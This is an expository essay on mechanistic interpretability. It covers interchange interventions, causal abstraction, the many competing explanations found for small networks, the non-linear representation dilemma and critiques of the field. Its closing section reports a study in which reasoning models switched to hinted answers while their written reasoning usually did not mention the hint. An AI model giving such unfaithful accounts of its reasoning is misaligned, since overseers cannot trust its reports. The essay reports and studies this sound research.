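Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations relate a model's inputs to its outputs. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study what happens in between, usually in neural networks. A network's units are arranged in layers, and each unit calculates a number, its *activation*, from the activations in the previous layer. The settings for these calculations come from training, so no engineer decided what any particular unit should do. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

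Anyone with a copy of a neural network can list every step between an input and an output, and can change any of them. Such a list is something like Railton's ideal text for this part of the causal history. But as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, it does not usually help anyone understand the principles behind the network's behaviour, so researchers look for a shorter description that still gets the causes right.

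### Studying a network like an organism

CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet, will classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. Feature attribution could show that the label mattered, but not why the model relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that this discovery made the mistake easy to explain and let researchers predict how CLIP would respond to other labels.

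Kästner and Crook recommend studying complex networks as biologists study organisms. Biologists divide a system into working parts, find where each function is carried out, and test their ideas by experiment. Kästner and Crook think that only a coordinated effort of this kind can explain how a whole network works, and that methods for explaining single outputs cannot do so even when combined.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that the field is looking for mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. The parts of the mechanism are hard to find because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look instead for *features*, patterns of activation across many units that correspond to something such as a curve or a positive tone. A *circuit* is a group of connected features or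 units that performs some task.

Williams and colleagues doubt that every network has one true set of features, though researchers sometimes write as if it did. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which of them is the real mechanism. Similarly, the best way to divide up a network may depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs or predict how it will handle new inputs.

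### Swapping one state for another

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A researcher suspects that it first adds $a$ and $b$, stores the sum in a certain group of units, and then adds $c$. Her hypothesis is a small causal model:

$$S = a + b, \qquad Y = S + c.$$

To test it, she runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the state of those units. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the units' state with the recorded one. If the units store the sum of the first two numbers, they now hold 9 instead of 3, and the network should output $9 + 3 = 12$ instead of 6. Geiger and colleagues call this an *interchange intervention*. It sets a variable from outside, as Woodward requires, but only to a state that the network produces for some input.

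An output of 12 would support the hypothesis, but it would not rule out some obvious rivals. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the corresponding number in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. A second test, with a state from a run on (10, 20, 40), separates the rivals:

| What the units store | Output with the state from (4, 5, 6) | Output with the state from (10, 20, 40) |
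|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 33 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 61 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 52 |
| $a$ alone | 9 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The general idea behind such tests is *causal abstraction*. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a detailed causal model of the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the simple model. We need a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the simple model, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on one to interventions on the other. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that has a translation,

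$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and work out its effect in the simple model.

A real network seldom fits a simple model perfectly. Researchers therefore report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), work on large networks aims only at approximate abstraction.

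### Variables spread across units

The network might not store the sum in separate units. Suppose one unit holds $2S + c$ and another holds $S - 2c$. For the input (1, 2, 3), $S$ and $c$ are both 3, so the units hold 9 and −3. To change $S$ to 9 and leave $c$ alone, the researcher has to set the units to 21 and 3. Copying both units from the run on (4, 5, 6) would change $c$ as well, and the network would output 15.

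She can solve this problem by translating the activations into new coordinates, one for $S$ and one for $c$, swapping the value of $S$, and translating back. Geiger and colleagues describe a case where this was necessary. A network was trained to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found these intermediate results in the network only after learning a suitable rotation of the coordinates.

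This makes the method much more powerful, but the researcher now chooses the translation as well as the hypothesis. Two papers from 2025 show how much can depend on the choice of translation.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether only one explanation can meet the field's own standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

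Méloux and colleagues began with circuits. Of all the possible sub-networks, 85 computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The units of each such circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. The researchers then started from algorithms and looked for units whose states matched the algorithm's variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

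Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

The number of circuits is less worrying than it looks, because the test for a circuit is weak. If a sub-network gives the right answers by itself, that shows only that it could have produced the output. Billy's rock could also have broken the bottle, but Suzy's rock broke it first. Showing that a circuit did produce the output requires intervening on it while the rest of the network is running. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed a test of that kind.

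Williams and colleagues' pluralism does not remove the difficulty either. Accounts of a cell and of an organ do not compete, because they answer different questions. But Méloux and colleagues found conflicting accounts even when the question and the kind of simplification stayed the same. These accounts disagree about which algorithm the network runs or which part of the network runs it.

They discuss several responses. A pragmatist could accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants a single answer could require more of an explanation, such as an account of the units it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation would not be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different one for using one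 more unit.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to a program's states is allowed, far too many things run far too many programs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a similar result for causal abstraction. If the mapping can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

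1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second condition helps explain why. If a layer's state still contains the whole input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input, calculate the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and label the state with that value. The mapping then does the calculation, and the network need not do it.

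Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice, even for networks that fail the fifth condition. On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complicated mappings were over 80 per cent accurate with an untrained network, whose settings were still random.

They then had language models complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the person who is not giving. With complicated mappings, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm in 100 per cent of tests, although they could not complete the sentences.

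This means a high score does not prove that a network runs an algorithm. An untrained model has learned nothing about names, so the algorithm cannot explain what the model does with them.

The obvious remedy is to limit the mappings. Most researchers already allow only *linear* ones, such as rotations, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results. With this limit, Sutter and colleagues' largest language model came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained. Later layers can also easily use information stored linearly, which is a reason to expect linear mappings to find the information a network uses.

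But researchers have found small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that record a symbol's position by the size of a pattern of activation rather than its direction. A linear mapping would miss this. Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma, because we may overlook part of what a network does if we use only linear mappings, but we can find anything if we put no limit on the mappings.

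### Implementation is cheap, explanation is not

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They are willing to accept that a system can easily count as implementing an algorithm, but they treat whether citing that algorithm explains the system's behaviour well as a separate question.

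In the example of the two pairs of objects, a device could have one part that records whether the first pair match and another that calculates the final answer directly from all four objects. No part records whether the second pair match, but we can work it out from the two parts' values, because the second pair match exactly when those values agree. Under this mapping, the device implements the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. However, to change only the result for the first pair, we would have to set the first part's value and rewire the second part.

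Many people would say that the device does not really use that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues trace this reaction to what we expect of a good explanation, which is rarely just to account for behaviour we have already seen. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If she succeeds by comparing the results for each pair, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to do the task with arrows too. If she fails, the algorithm was a poor explanation of her earlier success, however well it fitted.

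On this view, a mapping must follow how the system works, so that new inputs lead to the right values of the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that used only linear mappings to locate such variables in language models. The variables' locations helped predict how the models would do on changed versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two others when the currency is Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

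Predicting a network's behavior on new inputs is a better standard for an explanation than fitting old ones, but the new inputs must differ enough from the old. Sutter and colleagues scored their mappings on held-out examples, and untrained models still passed. Those examples, however, were of the same kind as the ones used to find the mappings. The standard also makes an explanation's quality depend on which future cases we care about, and it may not select one of Méloux and colleagues' 159 mappings if several predict equally well.

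### Is the project misguided?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that no refinement of these methods will be enough. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain behavior by adding up the contributions of neurons. Large AI models are complex systems too, and the parameters of the most advanced ones fill terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what such a model does, they say, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

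They also think this research has a poor record. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion settings, did one task. When they changed the format of the questions slightly, the parts they had identified accounted for less of its performance. Another popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-describes a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. It did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, and in March 2025 DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving work on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

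Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many units, which researchers can strengthen or suppress to change how a model behaves. But changing these patterns is also an intervention on internal causes. Williams and colleagues answer the charge of reductionism by arguing that a mechanism can have large parts as well as small ones, and that the small parts are no more real than the large ones. If they are right, the two sides disagree more about where to look and how much money to spend than about whether internal causes explain what a network does.

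The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. A simple model that correctly predicts the results of 99 per cent of interventions may explain very well what a network usually does. But it does not explain the remaining 1 per cent, and an average score does not show whether those cases matter.

### What the network has learned about the world

Some scientists hope to discover how the world works by interpreting successful models. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews these attempts, which have had mixed results so far. In models trained on proteins, sparse autoencoders have found features that match known biological concepts, such as the sites where other molecules bind. In models trained on gene activity in single cells, researchers found circuits that reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes regulate which. Models trained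 on the orbits of planets predicted the orbits accurately but had not learned Newton's mechanics.

Posner and colleagues conclude that this kind of research, like feature attribution, interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". They therefore propose training models from the start to represent mechanisms that the models can reuse across problems. Their paper describes a design but does not yet show that it works.

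### Asking the model

A language model can also explain itself in words. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this may not be an accurate report of what led to the answer. People are not always reliable when they explain their own choices either. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention drivers who cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next. Davidson's question about the woman who poisoned Charles applies here too, since a reason can make sense of an answer without being why the model gave it.

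In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint as something it had used. On average, Claude's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases and R1's in 39 per cent.

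On Lipton's account of contrastive explanation, explaining why the model chose this option rather than the one it chose before requires citing the relevant difference between the two runs, which is the hint. An argument that omits the hint, as the rest did, may be a good argument for the option, but it doesn't explain why the model's choice changed.

The written argument may still have affected the answer. The hint may have led the model to write an argument for the suggested option, and that argument may then have led to the answer. In that case, the stated reasons would be causes of the answer, and the model would have left out an earlier cause, the hint. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the written argument, leave the hint in place, and see whether the answer changed.
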